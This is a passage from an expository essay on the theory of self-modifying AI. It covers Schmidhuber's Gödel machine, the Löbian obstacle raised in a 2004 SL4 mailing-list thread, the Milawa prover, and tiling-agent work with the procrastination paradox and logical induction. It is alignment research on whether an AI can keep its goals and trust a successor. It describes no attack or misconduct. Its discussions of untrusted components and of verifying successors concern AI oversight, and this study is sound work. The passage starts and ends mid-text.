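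Expected utility also lets the machine trade safety for other benefits. Suppose its present program has a utility of 100, and a rewrite offers a 99 per cent chance of 200 and a 1 per cent chance of a disaster worth −1,000. The expected utility of the rewrite is 198 − 10 = 188, so the machine prefers it. If the utility function scored the worst case instead, the machine would reject the rewrite. A specification that forbids the disaster would also rule it out, however large the benefits. Programmers could build such a ban into the utility function, but they would first have to define the disaster correctly.

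Another of Schmidhuber's questioners asked what would prevent later self-changes from being destructive, since the target theorem seems to concern only the first. He replied that the machine makes the first change only if it can prove the change useful given all the later changes it leads to, so changes to the process of change need no separate proofs. The first proof therefore has to cover code that doesn't exist yet, as with the specification that refers to itself.

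The original problem solver does not have to pass any test. It acts from the first step, and Schmidhuber suggested that it could be an ordinary reinforcement learning program. Anyone who wanted to know the whole system was safe before switching it on would have to verify that program by other means.

### When the axioms are wrong

The risk of a false axiom is part of q, the shared risk that proofs cannot reduce. If the hardware axioms describe a chip slightly different from the real one, every rewrite may be a mistake even if every proof the machine finds is valid.

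The machine can detect some errors because it can add observations of its own memory to a proof. In a simple version of the design, however, these observations can make an error more harmful. Suppose an axiom implies that a certain bit is always 0, and a fault changes it to 1. If the machine reads the bit, it has a proof that the bit is 0 and an observation that it is 1. In standard logic, anything follows from a contradiction, so the machine could prove a target theorem for any program and install the first one it tried.

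Schmidhuber's answer was to use probabilities. He said that the most realistic version of the machine might treat its own hardware as unreliable, and then no theorem would be certain. An axiom that gives a bit a 99.9999 per cent chance of being 0 does not contradict an observation that it is 1. He thought probabilities also answered the objection that formal proof has no place in an uncertain world, since people already prove theorems about learning methods in random environments. But the probabilities also come from axioms, and a machine whose axioms give the true state of the world a probability of zero cannot learn the truth, however much it observes.

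### Changes the machine cannot prove

Some improvements cannot be proved. Schmidhuber acknowledged this but thought it should not worry anyone, because humans would be just as stuck when nobody can prove that a rewrite is useful. Moser and colleagues made the limitation precise with a simple measure that scores a program 1 if it eventually stops and outputs 1, and 0 otherwise. To confirm that one program improves on another, the machine has to prove that the old program scores 0, which may mean proving that it never stops. A computer could in principle list all the improvements that are provable in a given formal system, but not all the true ones. Any machine that requires proof therefore misses infinitely many improvements.

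This kind of failure is fairly safe, since the machine merely stays as it is. Schmidhuber's comparison with humans is less convincing, because people often adopt improvements on good evidence without proof. In November 2011, after a talk by Yudkowsky on how an AI might reason about its own proofs, readers of LessWrong, a discussion site he had founded, discussed the Gödel machine in a thread called *AI reflection problem*. One of them pointed out that the machine could not even provisionally adopt RSA, a widely used encryption method, without a proof that it was unbreakable. Schmidhuber's machine can assign probabilities to states of the environment, but not to unproved mathematical statements.

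Another commenter asked whether the machine would ever rewrite itself. The commenter argued that the target theorem sets such a high standard that the first rewrite to meet it would probably produce the best possible program. The machine could find that program in simple cases. For example, if pressing a lever gives the maximum reward, the machine can prove that it should start pressing at once, because waiting only loses reward. In harder cases, there may be no best program, or the axioms may be too weak to prove that a program is the best. The commenter saw no reason why the search would end in such cases and found no convincing answer in Schmidhuber's papers.

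The argument goes too far in treating the first rewrite as final. In the numerical example, the machine can install the 20-step routine, keep searching and improve again. Schmidhuber expected limited changes like this to be easier to justify by proof than total ones. He imagined a machine controlling an agent whose fridge is empty at 8 p.m., half an hour before the shops close. Using the relaxed theorem, the machine could prove that the agent should set off at once, and leave the details of the route for later.

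But the machine may be unable to make even limited rewrites. Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, examined what happens if the machine does not switch. It remains a Gödel machine, and it cannot prove that its own axioms are consistent. It therefore cannot rule out that its searcher will use a contradiction in them to "prove" some program useful, and that this program will happen to be the best one possible. So it cannot prove that a given rewrite is strictly better than carrying on as before. Pressing the lever avoids this problem because no later luck can make up for the reward lost by waiting, but few useful rewrites are so simple.

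The commenter proposed a simpler design with a fixed proof searcher that improves a separate program acting in the world. Whenever the searcher proved that a new version had higher expected utility than the current one, it would install the new version and continue. The searcher could never speed itself up, but it could give the other program the ability to modify itself. In this design, a rewrite no longer has to beat everything the machine might find later. The design assumes that the acting program does not interfere with the searcher, and the commenter admitted that the program might accidentally destroy the hardware they both ran on. In 2013, a comment under *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* listed Schmidhuber's rule for swapping programs among the unsolved problems and called it "underspecified".

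### Finding the proofs in practice

The searcher first gives each possible proof-building program a probability, usually higher for shorter programs. It then works in rounds. In round i, it runs every program whose probability P is at least 2⁻ⁱ for up to 2ⁱ × P steps. A program that needs k steps to produce its proof will therefore succeed after a total search of roughly k/P steps. The search is optimal in the limited sense that, because P is constant for a given program, the search time grows no faster than k as the problems get harder.

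The constant can be enormous. If there are ten possible instructions, a particular program of twenty instructions has a probability of 10⁻²⁰. If it needs 1,000 steps to produce a proof, the search takes about 10²³ steps, or roughly three million years at a billion steps per second. Schmidhuber criticised earlier optimal search methods for such slowdowns and stressed that a Gödel machine could remove them by rewriting its searcher. But the machine must first use the original searcher to find the proof that permits the rewrite.

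Schmidhuber replied to doubts about automated proof by pointing to results such as the four-colour theorem, whose proofs depend heavily on computers. Programmers could also add useful theorems as axioms so that the machine would not have to prove them. He ended the paper by asking which theorems to add. Theorem provers have since become far stronger, and a modern one would be much better at searching for proofs than the original searcher. But even a better prover cannot prove what the axioms do not imply, and every theorem added by hand is another possible source of error.

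Bas Steunebrink, a researcher in Schmidhuber's group, tried to build a Gödel machine in collaboration with MIRI. In a 2013 interview with MIRI, *Bas Steunebrink on Self-Reflective Programming*, he described Sleight, a system in which programs can inspect and change their own running code. Sleight divides its work into very small blocks and can be interrupted between any two of them, so a program on an ordinary desktop computer has about 50 million chances per second to examine itself. Steunebrink considered this part of the problem solved.

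The proofs were harder, and Steunebrink was still working on a description of the system's operation that programs inside it could use in their reasoning. Automated provers are usually built on the assumption that what they reason about does not change. In a Gödel machine, the prover must reason about a running program that has limited time and memory and contains the prover itself. Steunebrink was not optimistic that anyone could simply start such a machine and wait. He expected that people would have to spend a lot of time with a growing AI, testing and correcting it much as they do with children.

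Some later systems use Gödel's name but do not require proof. The Darwin Gödel Machine judges its rewrites by benchmark results, as *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) notes. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) replaces proof with statistical tests.

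## Can a proof system approve its own replacement? The 2004 SL4 discussion

Keeping a self-modifying AI true to its goals once looked like the easy part of Friendly AI. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) divided the work into three problems. The hardest was finding a framework for the AI's invariant that would not lead it to wipe out humanity by default. Choosing something good for the AI to do was moderately difficult. He called keeping a well-specified invariant in place while the AI rewrote itself "relatively straightforward from a theoretical standpoint".

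That was in May 2004. In October he posted "A difficulty with AI reflectivity" to SL4, about how an AI could reason about its own reasoning. Within days he called the difficulty a sign of "a very deep AI challenge". His example was the Gödel machine, and the difficulty came from Löb's theorem, published in 1955.

### Löb's theorem

Take a formal system T that is strong enough for ordinary arithmetic. Its formulas and proofs are strings of symbols, so one can number them, and statements about proofs then become statements about numbers, which T can express. Write T ⊢ A for "T proves A". Write □A for the formula inside T which states that a proof of A in T exists. The logician Martin Löb showed that, for any sentence A:

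If T ⊢ □A → A, then T ⊢ A.

In words, if T proves "if A is provable, then A is true", then T already proves A. This is odd because anyone who trusts T believes □A → A for every A, but T can prove it only when T can also prove A. If A is the false sentence 0 = 1, then □A → A amounts to "T never proves 0 = 1", which means that T is consistent. So a consistent T cannot prove its own consistency, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

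The textbook *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* derives Löb's theorem from three rules about provability:

1. If T ⊢ A, then T ⊢ □A. When T has a proof, it can also prove that the proof exists.
2. T ⊢ □(A → B) → (□A → □B). Joining a proof of "if A then B" to a proof of A gives a proof of B.
3. T ⊢ □A → □□A. This is the first rule, proved inside T.

The derivation also needs a sentence S that T proves equivalent to □S → A, or roughly "if this sentence is provable, then A". Gödel's method for building self-referring formulas supplies one.

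| Line | T proves | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | S → (□S → A) | How S was built |
| 2 | □S → □(□S → A) | Line 1, rules 1 and 2 |
| 3 | □S → (□□S → □A) | Line 2, rule 2 |
| 4 | □S → □□S | Rule 3 |
| 5 | □S → □A | Lines 3 and 4 |
| 6 | □A → A | The assumption |
| 7 | □S → A | Lines 5 and 6 |
| 8 | S | Line 7, and how S was built |
| 9 | □S | Line 8, rule 1 |
| 10 | A | Lines 7 and 9 |

The textbook compares this with a joke argument for the existence of Santa Claus. Let S be the sentence "if S is true, Santa Claus is real". Suppose S is true. Then, by what S states, Santa Claus is real. This shows that if S is true, Santa Claus is real, which is S itself. So S is true, and Santa Claus is real. In everyday language, the same argument can prove any claim. In T, "provable" replaces "true", and the argument works only if T can prove line 6.

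In his opening post, Yudkowsky credited the logician Alfred Tarski with an argument, based on Löb's theorem, that a language becomes inconsistent if it includes a truth predicate for itself, meaning an expression that picks out exactly the language's true sentences. Tarski had published that result in the 1930s, some twenty years before Löb's theorem, but the two results are closely related.

### How the theorem blocks a new proof checker

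Suppose a Gödel machine has a slow proof checker, and its searcher finds a replacement that uses the same axioms but runs twice as fast. Schmidhuber's design allows the switch only after a proof that switching is useful. But the new checker will then approve later rewrites, and those will be improvements only if the statements it accepts are true. Yudkowsky concluded that the machine must first prove that, for any statement P, if the new checker accepts P, then P holds.

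Let P be "installing program X raises utility". The new checker can accept P only if T proves P, so the machine seems to need T ⊢ □P → P for every program X the new checker might examine, including programs that would damage the machine. By Löb's theorem, T proves □P → P only if it already proves P. For the harmful programs P is false, so if T's axioms are true, T can prove neither P nor □P → P.

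This problem doesn't arise for particular proofs. Given a finished proof of P, the machine can go through the lines and derive P itself. But it lacks the general statement that anything it can prove is true, which would cover proofs nobody has found yet. It needs that statement because the old checker will be gone by the time those proofs are found.

Each extra consistency axiom lets a machine replace its prover only once. In a passage quoted in a reply by another subscriber, Paul Fidika, Yudkowsky supposed that the machine starts with Theory-1, which consists of a weaker system, Theory-0, plus the axiom that Theory-0 is consistent. A Theory-1 machine can write a new prover and prove it consistent, but the new prover will use Theory-0. It therefore lacks the extra axiom and cannot approve any further rewrites. Programmers could stack more such axioms, each asserting the consistency of everything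 below it, but a machine that started with a hundred could replace its prover only a hundred times, losing one axiom each time.

Consistency is also too weak a requirement. If Theory-0 is consistent, it remains consistent with the false axiom "Theory-0 is inconsistent" added, because Theory-0 cannot refute that axiom. Theory-1 can prove this. So a machine that checked only for consistency could install a prover with a false axiom about arithmetic.

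### Comparing the new checker with the old one

Goertzel's first reaction was that Yudkowsky was asking more of the machine than necessary. He suggested a weaker condition, that if the new checker accepts P, then either P is true or the old checker would have accepted P. Löb's theorem doesn't prevent the machine from proving this. The machine can do so whenever it can prove that the new checker accepts only what the old one would accept, because then the second alternative always holds.

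The condition is a little looser than it looks. Gödel's method also gives a sentence G that is equivalent to "the old checker never accepts a proof of G". One of Goertzel's two alternatives must hold for G, so a new checker could accept G and still meet the condition, even though the old checker cannot prove G if it is consistent.

Wei Dai replied with a stricter and simpler condition. He wrote that the purpose of looking for a new prover is to prove theorems faster, not to prove more of them. The machine therefore only has to show that the two provers accept exactly the same theorems. It does not have to prove P itself. Showing that two programs give the same answers is ordinary program verification. The condition is trivially true if the programs are identical, whereas the machine could not meet Yudkowsky's original demand even for an exact copy of its own checker.

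For example, suppose the old checker rereads a lemma's proof every time a longer proof uses the lemma. If the lemma's proof has 1,000 lines and the longer proof uses the lemma 50 times, the old checker reads 50,000 lines. A new checker that stores the lemma reads those 1,000 lines once and looks up the result 49 times. To show that the two checkers accept the same theorems, the machine must prove that the stored lemma cannot change between uses, but it does not have to prove that the lemma is true.

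### Why faster may not be better

Yudkowsky answered on 21 October that a Gödel machine could not act on such a proof, because Schmidhuber's rule requires higher expected utility, and a system that does the same thing faster "might be generating dreadfully wrong answers even faster". He imagined a machine whose starting program keeps pressing a button that gives it the equivalent of an electric shock. If each shock lowers utility by one and the program would have pressed the button 100 times, a rewrite that doubles its speed changes the total from −100 to −200, even though the proof that both programs do the same thing is correct.

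Likewise, speeding up a proof checker is good if the rewrites it approves are good, which the machine cannot prove. Yudkowsky concluded that the machine would have to assume that its checker works, and the question was how to add this assumption without conflicting with Gödel's and Löb's theorems.

He sketched a possible fix that would split the machine into the checker and everything else, with a different test for changes to each part. A rewrite of anything other than the checker would have to raise expected utility, assuming that the checker accepts only correct theorems. He was not sure this assumption was safe to make. A rewrite of the checker would have to pass something close to Dai's test, a proof that the old checker would accept everything the new one accepts, with no requirement about utility.

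With this split, the machine can no longer rewrite every part of itself by one standard, although Schmidhuber had presented it as fully self-modifying. Some parts, such as the interface between the checker and everything else, have to stay fixed. The old formal system would also have to contain a complete description of itself to serve as the standard for later checkers. Yudkowsky knew of no existing mathematics for this, and warned that his whole argument might contain a catastrophic flaw because he had not formalised it.

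### Milawa, a prover that replaces its own checker

Something very like this now exists. *The reflective Milawa theorem prover is sound* (Davis and Myreen, 2015) describes a theorem prover whose core is 1,700 lines of code. The first 800 lines are a simple proof checker. It accepts only proofs with every step written out, which makes them enormous. The proof of one easy lemma about lists took up 4.7 million memory cells. A more powerful checker could take bigger steps and would need much shorter proofs.

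The core has a command for switching to a new checker, but it works only after someone proves what Davis and Myreen call a fidelity claim. This claim states that whenever the new checker accepts a proof of a formula, there is a fully written-out proof of that formula that the original checker would accept. Milawa starts with its simple checker and moves through ten stronger ones, and the fidelity claim is proved for each before it takes over. Because each new checker is compared with the original, small departures cannot build up from one replacement to the next. The core's command handler stays the same throughout, much as Yudkowsky expected.

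None of this shows that the original checker is right. According to the project's web page, *Milawa*, the first checker is short enough for mathematicians to verify in the usual way, by reading it. Davis and Myreen used a separate theorem prover, HOL4, to prove that Milawa's logic is sound, that the core follows that logic, and that the machine code beneath the core runs the core correctly. The result still depends on a model of the processor, 200 lines of unverified code that set up the memory, and HOL4 itself. Löb's theorem doesn't rule out such a proof, because the proof comes from outside the system it is about.

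Milawa also shows that the test is weak. A checker that rejected every proof would pass, since it would never accept anything the original rejects. Yudkowsky had noted that it was unclear how the machine would judge one admissible checker better than another. In Milawa, people make that judgment when they choose which checker to write.

### Putting the test into the axioms

Dai did not think the machine had to be split. In a second reply, which Yudkowsky quoted on 22 October, he proposed keeping Schmidhuber's design unchanged and choosing its axioms carefully. The machine would still require a proof of higher expected utility for every rewrite. But under these axioms, the only way to prove this of a new checker would be to prove that it accepts exactly the same proofs as the old one, only faster.

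Yudkowsky wanted to know which axioms would do that. He could imagine proofs that a shortcut always gives the right answer. Chess programs, for instance, skip lines of play that cannot affect their choice of move, and one can prove that they choose the same move as they would after a full search. Proving that a shortcut is *probably* worth having seemed to him a different kind of problem. If a program guesses the value of a position correctly 95 per cent of the time, the usefulness of its guesses depends on which positions come up and how much harm the mistakes do, and each of those probabilities depends on earlier ones. A proof about the expected utility of a theorem prover that rewrites game-playing programs would be harder still. He had never come across a formal system for expected utility, though he allowed that one might exist in literature he had not read.

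Dai's proposal doesn't need most of this. An axiom could state that a faster checker that accepts the same theorems is an improvement, and then the machine wouldn't have to work out any probabilities. The axiom would be false for a machine like the one with the electric shocks, but people who switch on a Gödel machine already rely on its checker working, and the axiom would build the same assumption into the machine. Nobody on the list wrote down such an axiom and showed that it could be safely combined with the others, so Yudkowsky's question remained open.

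Dai himself also saw that the machine would miss improvements it could not prove and could not repair a bug in its axioms. Someone might define the utility function carelessly, and he did not see how anyone could define it safely for a general AI. Yudkowsky replied that this was the entire problem of Friendly AI in a nutshell.

Yudkowsky was also dissatisfied because he thought the deep problem was building an AI that could weigh the merits of classical and intuitionistic mathematics, and neither Dai's rule nor his own one-way test involved such a comparison. Intuitionists do not assume that every statement is either true or false, so they accept fewer proofs. An AI that followed Dai's rule could never switch between the two. Under Yudkowsky's test, it could switch from classical to intuitionistic arithmetic, since every theorem of the second is a theorem of the first, but it could never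 switch back.

### Living with doubt or with contradictions

Other subscribers questioned the demand for proof. Michael Roy Ames wrote on 19 October that people do not "go up in flames" over such paradoxes, because they accept a reasonable level of doubt and move on. He argued that a designer could make that level as small as they liked. He also thought the Santa Claus argument was a problem only for toy systems, since a system in contact with the world can check outside itself. He believed an AI should test its improvements in reality even when it has proved them correct.

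This advice works for beliefs about Santa Claus but is less useful for a new proof checker, because the AI must verify a claim about every proof the checker will ever accept and can test only a sample of them. But Ames was right that some doubt is tolerable, provided that it concerns something all the versions share, such as the axioms, and that each rewrite doesn't introduce new doubt.

A machine that reasons in probabilities still has to decide how far to trust its own later probabilities, and self-reference causes trouble there too. The later post *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* describes a way to reduce the problem. A system can assign almost exactly 30 per cent to a sentence equivalent to "my probability for this sentence is below 30 per cent", while remaining slightly unsure whether the probability it assigned is above or below 30 per cent. A consistent assignment exists, but the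 proof doesn't show how to compute it, and nobody had yet worked out whether it solved the problem of self-modification.

Fidika thought the real obstacle was complexity. Suppose someone asks an AI for the first string of n digits that no program shorter than n digits can print. If n is large enough compared with the AI's code, any answer must be wrong, because the AI together with the question is a shorter program that prints it. Fidika inferred that a seed AI would have to draw on its environment to recognise some improvements, and that waiting for the environment would rule out a hard takeoff. This limit exists, but Yudkowsky's difficulty arises even when the new checker is no more complex than the old one and doesn't need to prove anything new.

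Goertzel also suggested an AI that could tolerate contradictions. A paraconsistent logic drops the standard rule that a contradiction implies everything, so a contradiction does only local damage. Goertzel thought that such an AI, pushed by chance or by contact with the world, could reach ideas that its axioms would never have led to, though he admitted the obvious risks. Yudkowsky agreed that tolerance of contradictions was desirable for safety, and noted that people have it, since nobody concludes from 2 + 2 = 5 that Gertrude Stein is Queen of England. But he held that actually believing a contradiction always indicated a mistake. An inconsistent system can easily prove itself consistent, but its proofs are worthless unless it tends to prove true things rather than false ones.

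Some philosophers hope for more from such logics. *Are We Paraconsistent?* mentions that a paraconsistent system might prove its own Gödel sentence, which no consistent classical system can. However, tolerating contradictions is not enough to escape Löb's theorem, because none of the ten lines of the derivation uses the rule that a contradiction implies everything. A logic that avoids the theorem has to give up something else, such as the step from lines 3 and 4 to line 5, which uses the assumption □S twice. Giving up that step would also make ordinary reasoning harder.

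### From checking proofs to acting on them

Dai's answer works for the checker as long as the set of acceptable theorems never changes. Once people decide to trust the first checker and accept that a faster one with the same theorems is an improvement, the machine can replace its checker any number of times. It does not lose an axiom with each replacement, as it would in going from Theory-1 to Theory-0.

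The difficulty comes back when the program to be replaced also acts. Suppose an AI takes an action only if T proves the action safe, and it considers building a successor that follows the same rule on faster hardware. The AI can prove that the successor will act on the same proofs it would. But building the successor is itself an action, so the AI needs a proof that building it is safe, and that depends on what the successor will do. The AI knows only that the successor will have found a proof in T that each action it takes is safe. To conclude that an action is safe, the AI again needs □P → P, where P is "this action is safe", even for actions that nobody has thought of yet. By this reasoning, the AI cannot approve a copy of itself, although it can approve a copy of its proof checker.

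The AI could prove that building the successor is safe if whatever T proves is true. But its rule doesn't allow it to act on a conditional statement, and if the programmers add the condition as an axiom, they get a stronger system with the same problem. They could instead keep the original checker running to examine each new proof, as some present-day schemes do, but then the AI can never hand over its decisions completely. In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* (2013), Yudkowsky and Herreshoff reported technical methods for avoiding the obstacle, but added that these only partly addressed the underlying puzzles.

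## Tiling agents and later attempts to let a system trust its successor

In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* (2013), Yudkowsky and Herreshoff mathematically modeled the difficulty of approving a successor that acts. A tiling agent is one whose decision rule approves building successors that use the same rule, so the rule repeats from version to version like tiles across a floor. If the rule contains a good goal, every later version inherits it. According to the paper, the two refined the work with the mathematicians Mihály Bárász and Paul Christiano at MIRI workshops in November 2012 and April 2013.

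### The model and the step that fails

An agent A has a formal system T and a goal G. Let b be the statement that A takes a certain action. The agent's rule is:

A takes the action only if T ⊢ b → G.

Suppose A controls a greenhouse, and G is that the temperature inside never falls below freezing. A may close a vent if T proves, from axioms about the greenhouse, that closing it leads to G. Another thing A can do is build A′, a program on faster hardware with the same system, goal and rule, and hand the greenhouse over to it. Write β for the statement that A does this. A now needs T ⊢ β → G, and the natural proof has five steps:

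1. If β, then A′ controls the greenhouse.
2. A′ takes an action c only if it has a proof in T of c → G.
3. So □(c → G) holds for whatever action c A′ takes.
4. So c → G.
5. A′ takes c, so G.

T can prove the first three steps from the axioms about the hardware and the code of A′. The fourth step requires □(c → G) → (c → G) for every action A′ might take, which T cannot prove in general because of Löb's theorem.

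If A could work out everything A′ would do, A could find all those proofs itself and skip the fourth step. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff ruled this out with their Vingean principle, named after the novelist Vernor Vinge, which requires an agent to approve a successor without knowing exactly what it will do. An agent that could predict every move of a smarter program would have little reason to build it.

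### The procrastination paradox

The simplest fix is to add an axiom to T stating that whatever T proves from its axioms, including this one, is true. By Löb's theorem, this makes T inconsistent, so the agent can prove b → G for any action b, including leaving the vents open all winter.

Fallenstein and Soares showed what is wrong with this repair through an example that needs no formal logic. An agent wants a certain button to get pressed and does not care when. At each step it can press the button or do nothing, and doing nothing leaves it in exactly the same position at the next step. It reasons that if it waits, its next version will either press the button or find an argument that the button will get pressed anyway. Either way the button gets pressed, so waiting is fine. Every later version reasons identically, and nobody ever presses it. This is called the procrastination paradox. A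 repair to the Löbian obstacle has to let an agent rely on its successor without letting it put its work off forever.

An agent that reasons in ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, passes this test, but only because of the Löbian obstacle. It cannot prove that its next version's arguments will be correct, so it cannot justify waiting and presses the button. For the same reason, it cannot approve even a safe successor.

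More generally, an agent passes if its formal system is sound, meaning that the system proves only true statements. The agent waits only after proving that the button will get pressed, and if the system is sound, the button will get pressed. A repair therefore passes if all the systems it uses are sound.

### A chain of ever weaker systems

A second repair relies on the fact that a stronger system can prove a weaker one reliable. Let T₀ be an ordinary system such as ZFC. T₁ adds to T₀, for every statement φ, the axiom that if T₀ proves φ, then φ. T₂ extends T₁ in the same way, and so on. Each new system thus asserts that the theorems of the one below it are true. The stack of axioms that Yudkowsky considered in 2004 asserted only that the systems below were consistent.

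If the first greenhouse controller uses T₃, it can have three successors:

| Agent | Formal system | Successor it can approve | Axiom that fills the gap at step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A₃ | T₃ | A₂ | What T₂ proves is true |
| A₂ | T₂ | A₁ | What T₁ proves is true |
| A₁ | T₁ | A₀ | What T₀ proves is true |
| A₀ | T₀ | None | None |

A₃ can justify building A₂ because A₂ will act only on proofs in T₂, and T₃ has an axiom stating that such proofs are correct. A₃ doesn't have to examine A₁ or A₀ separately, because building A₁ would be one of A₂'s actions, and A₂ would need a proof in T₂ that it leads to G. At the end of the chain, A₀ can still open and close vents, but it cannot hand the greenhouse over to another program of the same kind.

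This repair works for any goal, and it passes the button test if all the systems are sound. But the programmers have to fix the number of successors at the start. Fallenstein and Soares used T₇ as their example, which allows seven rewrites, and called the solution unsatisfactory. To rewrite itself a billion times, an AI would have to start at T₁,₀₀₀,₀₀₀,₀₀₀, and each version could prove a little less than the one before. Using ordinals to extend the numbering past all the finite numbers doesn't help, because every descending sequence of ordinals comes to an end.

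### The parametric method

Benja Fallenstein found a way to avoid the descent by putting an unspecified number into the formal system. In one version of this parametric method, a system T_K has an extra symbol K, which stands for some whole number that the axioms never identify. For every statement φ(K) there is an axiom:

If K > 0 and T_K proves φ(K), then φ(K − 1).

So the system can rely on its own theorems, provided that it lowers K by one each time. This would normally weaken what the agent can conclude, but a suitable goal makes up for the loss. Suppose the greenhouse controller acts only if T_K proves that the temperature will stay above freezing for the next K minutes, and it can hand over to a copy that will start in one minute. The copy will act only on a proof that the greenhouse will be safe for K minutes from then. By the axiom, the first controller can conclude that the greenhouse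 will be safe for K − 1 minutes after the copy starts. It checks the first minute itself, which completes the K minutes its rule requires. The copy uses the same T_K and can approve a copy of its own in the same way, so the handovers can continue indefinitely.

The new axioms do not make the system inconsistent. If K is 0, they are trivially true. If every theorem of T_K is true when K is n, then the axioms are also true when K is n + 1, since they state only what already holds for n. By induction, every theorem of T_K is true for every K. A person who follows this argument can conclude that the greenhouse will never freeze.

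The controller itself cannot draw that conclusion, because T_K does not prove that its theorems hold for all values of K. It also has trouble using its predecessors' results. If an earlier version proved a fact of arithmetic that does not mention K, and left no copy of the proof, the axiom gives the later version only "if K > 0, then this fact holds". The later version cannot remove the condition, because T_K does not prove that K > 0. The method as described also needs a goal that divides into steps, such as staying safe for another minute. Getting the button pressed in the procrastination paradox is not such a goal. The agent could conclude only that the button will get pressed if K > 0, which is not enough for its rule, so it doesn't wait.

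### Agents inside their environment

In most formal models, an agent receives observations and sends out actions but is not itself part of the world. A real AI runs on a physical machine that people can open, move or switch off. Fallenstein and Soares therefore used a model that treats the agent's future versions as an ordinary part of its environment. Each action in this model includes the agent's next internal state. Keeping its code unchanged is therefore also a choice of successor, which the agent must justify in the same way as a complete redesign.

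Their agent has a fallback policy, which could be to do nothing, and a suggester, a clever component that nobody fully trusts. The suggester may propose another action, but it has to supply a proof in T that the action has at least as high an expected utility as the fallback. The agent takes the proposed action only if the proof is valid, and otherwise uses the fallback. People who believe that T's theorems are true can see that this agent does at least as well as its fallback policy.

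Now the suggester proposes a rewrite. Suppose utilities run from 0 to 1, and the old fallback is worth 0.6. After the rewrite there is a 5 per cent chance that the boundary between the agent and the world breaks down, for instance because someone takes the machine apart, and that outcome is worth 0.2. Otherwise the new version runs, and its fallback policy is worth 0.7. The expected utility is 0.05 × 0.2 + 0.95 × 0.7 = 0.675, so the rewrite is worth making if the new version does at least as well as its own fallback. The programmers used this argument to justify the first version, but the agent cannot use it, because it would have to assume that what T proves is true. If T did contain that assumption for the relevant statement, then by Löb's theorem T would also prove that every possible action is at least as good as the new fallback, which would make the new fallback the worst possible policy.

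Fallenstein and Soares considered one of Fallenstein's results more promising than the descending chain. It shows that there is an infinite series of sound systems T₀, T₁, T₂, … in which each system proves that certain theorems of the next are true. The agent moves up the series and never reaches an end. These theorems have the form "for every time t, such-and-such holds at t", where a computer can check each t. "The AI does not destroy the world by time t" would qualify if the environment is computable, but "Somebody presses the button at some time" would not. Because the systems are sound, the agent cannot put off pressing the button forever.

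A comparison of expected rewards can have the required form if later rewards count for less, so the restriction is less severe than it looks. Suppose the reward at each step is at most 1, and the steps have weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. A plan that earns nothing in its first two steps can earn at most 1/4 from then on, so it is already worse than a fallback that earns 1/2 in its first step. "The plan does at least as well as the fallback" therefore means that no such calculation, however many steps it covers, shows the plan doing worse. Even so, the two authors concluded that a fully satisfying solution was still an open problem.

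### From certainty to probability

Real agents rarely have proofs about the physical world, so they would have to weigh probabilities. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff gave what they called a very crude extension of their model to expected utility, and left open how a self-modifying agent that reasons in probabilities should decide. One difficulty is that further evidence can overturn a probability, whereas a proof stays valid whatever else the agent learns. The arrangement with the untrusted suggester therefore no longer works, because a suggester can make a bad plan look likely to succeed by presenting only the favourable evidence, although it could not make a false statement provable by leaving things out.

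Probabilities do help with Löb's theorem itself. In 2013 Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Bárász set out the method by which a system stays slightly unsure of its own probabilities. Their reflection principle covers every statement φ and all rational numbers a and b:

If a < P(φ) < b, then P(a < P(φ) < b) = 1.

If the system gives φ a probability of 0.42, it is certain that it gives φ a probability between 0.41 and 0.43, and between 0.4199 and 0.4201, but it need not be certain that the probability is exactly 0.42. This is a form of self-knowledge, but an agent also needs a reason to think that its successor's beliefs will be right. Fallenstein and Soares also reported that the system suffers from the procrastination paradox in almost the same form as systems based on proof. The ordinary rules of probability for logical statements do not rule out the mistake, because they allow an agent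 to be certain that the button gets pressed at some step while giving each step a probability of zero.

Logical induction, which Scott Garrabrant and four colleagues at MIRI published in 2016, came closer to letting a system trust its successor. It is a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted, and for improving those probabilities over time. One can think of each probability as the price of a share that pays one dollar if the statement is true. Each day the method sets a price for every statement it considers, and its prices must prevent any trader using a reasonably fast program from making unlimited profits while risking only a limited sum.

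The self-trust property follows from this. Let Pₙ(φ) be the price of φ on day n, and let m be some later day. Then, roughly:

Pₙ(φ | Pₘ(φ) ≥ p) ≳ p

Logical induction gives a statement φ a probability of at least about p, conditional on its later probability for φ being at least p. For example, its probability today that some very remote digit of π is a 7 might be 0.1. Conditional on next year's probability being 0.99, today's rises to about 0.99, even without next year's calculation. If this regularly failed, a trader betting at these probabilities could profit from the difference. Löb's theorem stops a formal system from proving "if I prove φ, then φ", but logical induction has a workable substitute that uses probabilities in place of proof.

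The property holds only in the limit. The symbol ≳ allows for an error that shrinks towards zero as n grows, and the theorem doesn't bound how long the error takes to become small. James Payor, who has also worked on tiling, pointed this out in the comments on *Working through a small tiling result* (2025). Misleading beliefs can persist for any finite period, so it is unclear what justifies relying on the probabilities that matter for safety at a given moment.

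Trusting a successor's beliefs is different from trusting its actions. Abram Demski, a former MIRI researcher, wrote in *Seeking Collaborators* (2024) that the only tiling result for agents that make decisions by logical induction was a limited one by Sam Eisenstat. It covers utility functions for which enough early actions determine the score to within any chosen margin. It does not cover the goal of pressing a button at some time, because no number of steps without a press settles whether one will follow.

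### Tiling results from 2025

*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) defines trust without requiring an agent to prove its successor safe. Under this definition, an agent trusts a later version of itself if, given the chance to modify that version, it does not prefer to. The paper studies agents that follow updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, five years after the SL4 thread. Such an agent chooses the action it would have wanted to commit to before it knew what situation it would be in.

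The result is easy to prove if the agent chooses its responses to all possible situations at once. Every plan that includes self-modification leads to the same outward behaviour as some plan without it, and Demski and colleagues assumed that utility depends only on behaviour, so the modification gains nothing. They found this unsatisfying because the agent settles everything in advance and never relies on a later decision.

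Their main theorem concerns an agent that makes each choice when it comes up. In the morning, the greenhouse controller could rewire itself so that it is bound to open a vent at noon. The proof compares this with leaving its wiring alone:

1. Rewiring is worth the same as pretending to rewire and then opening the vent at noon anyway.
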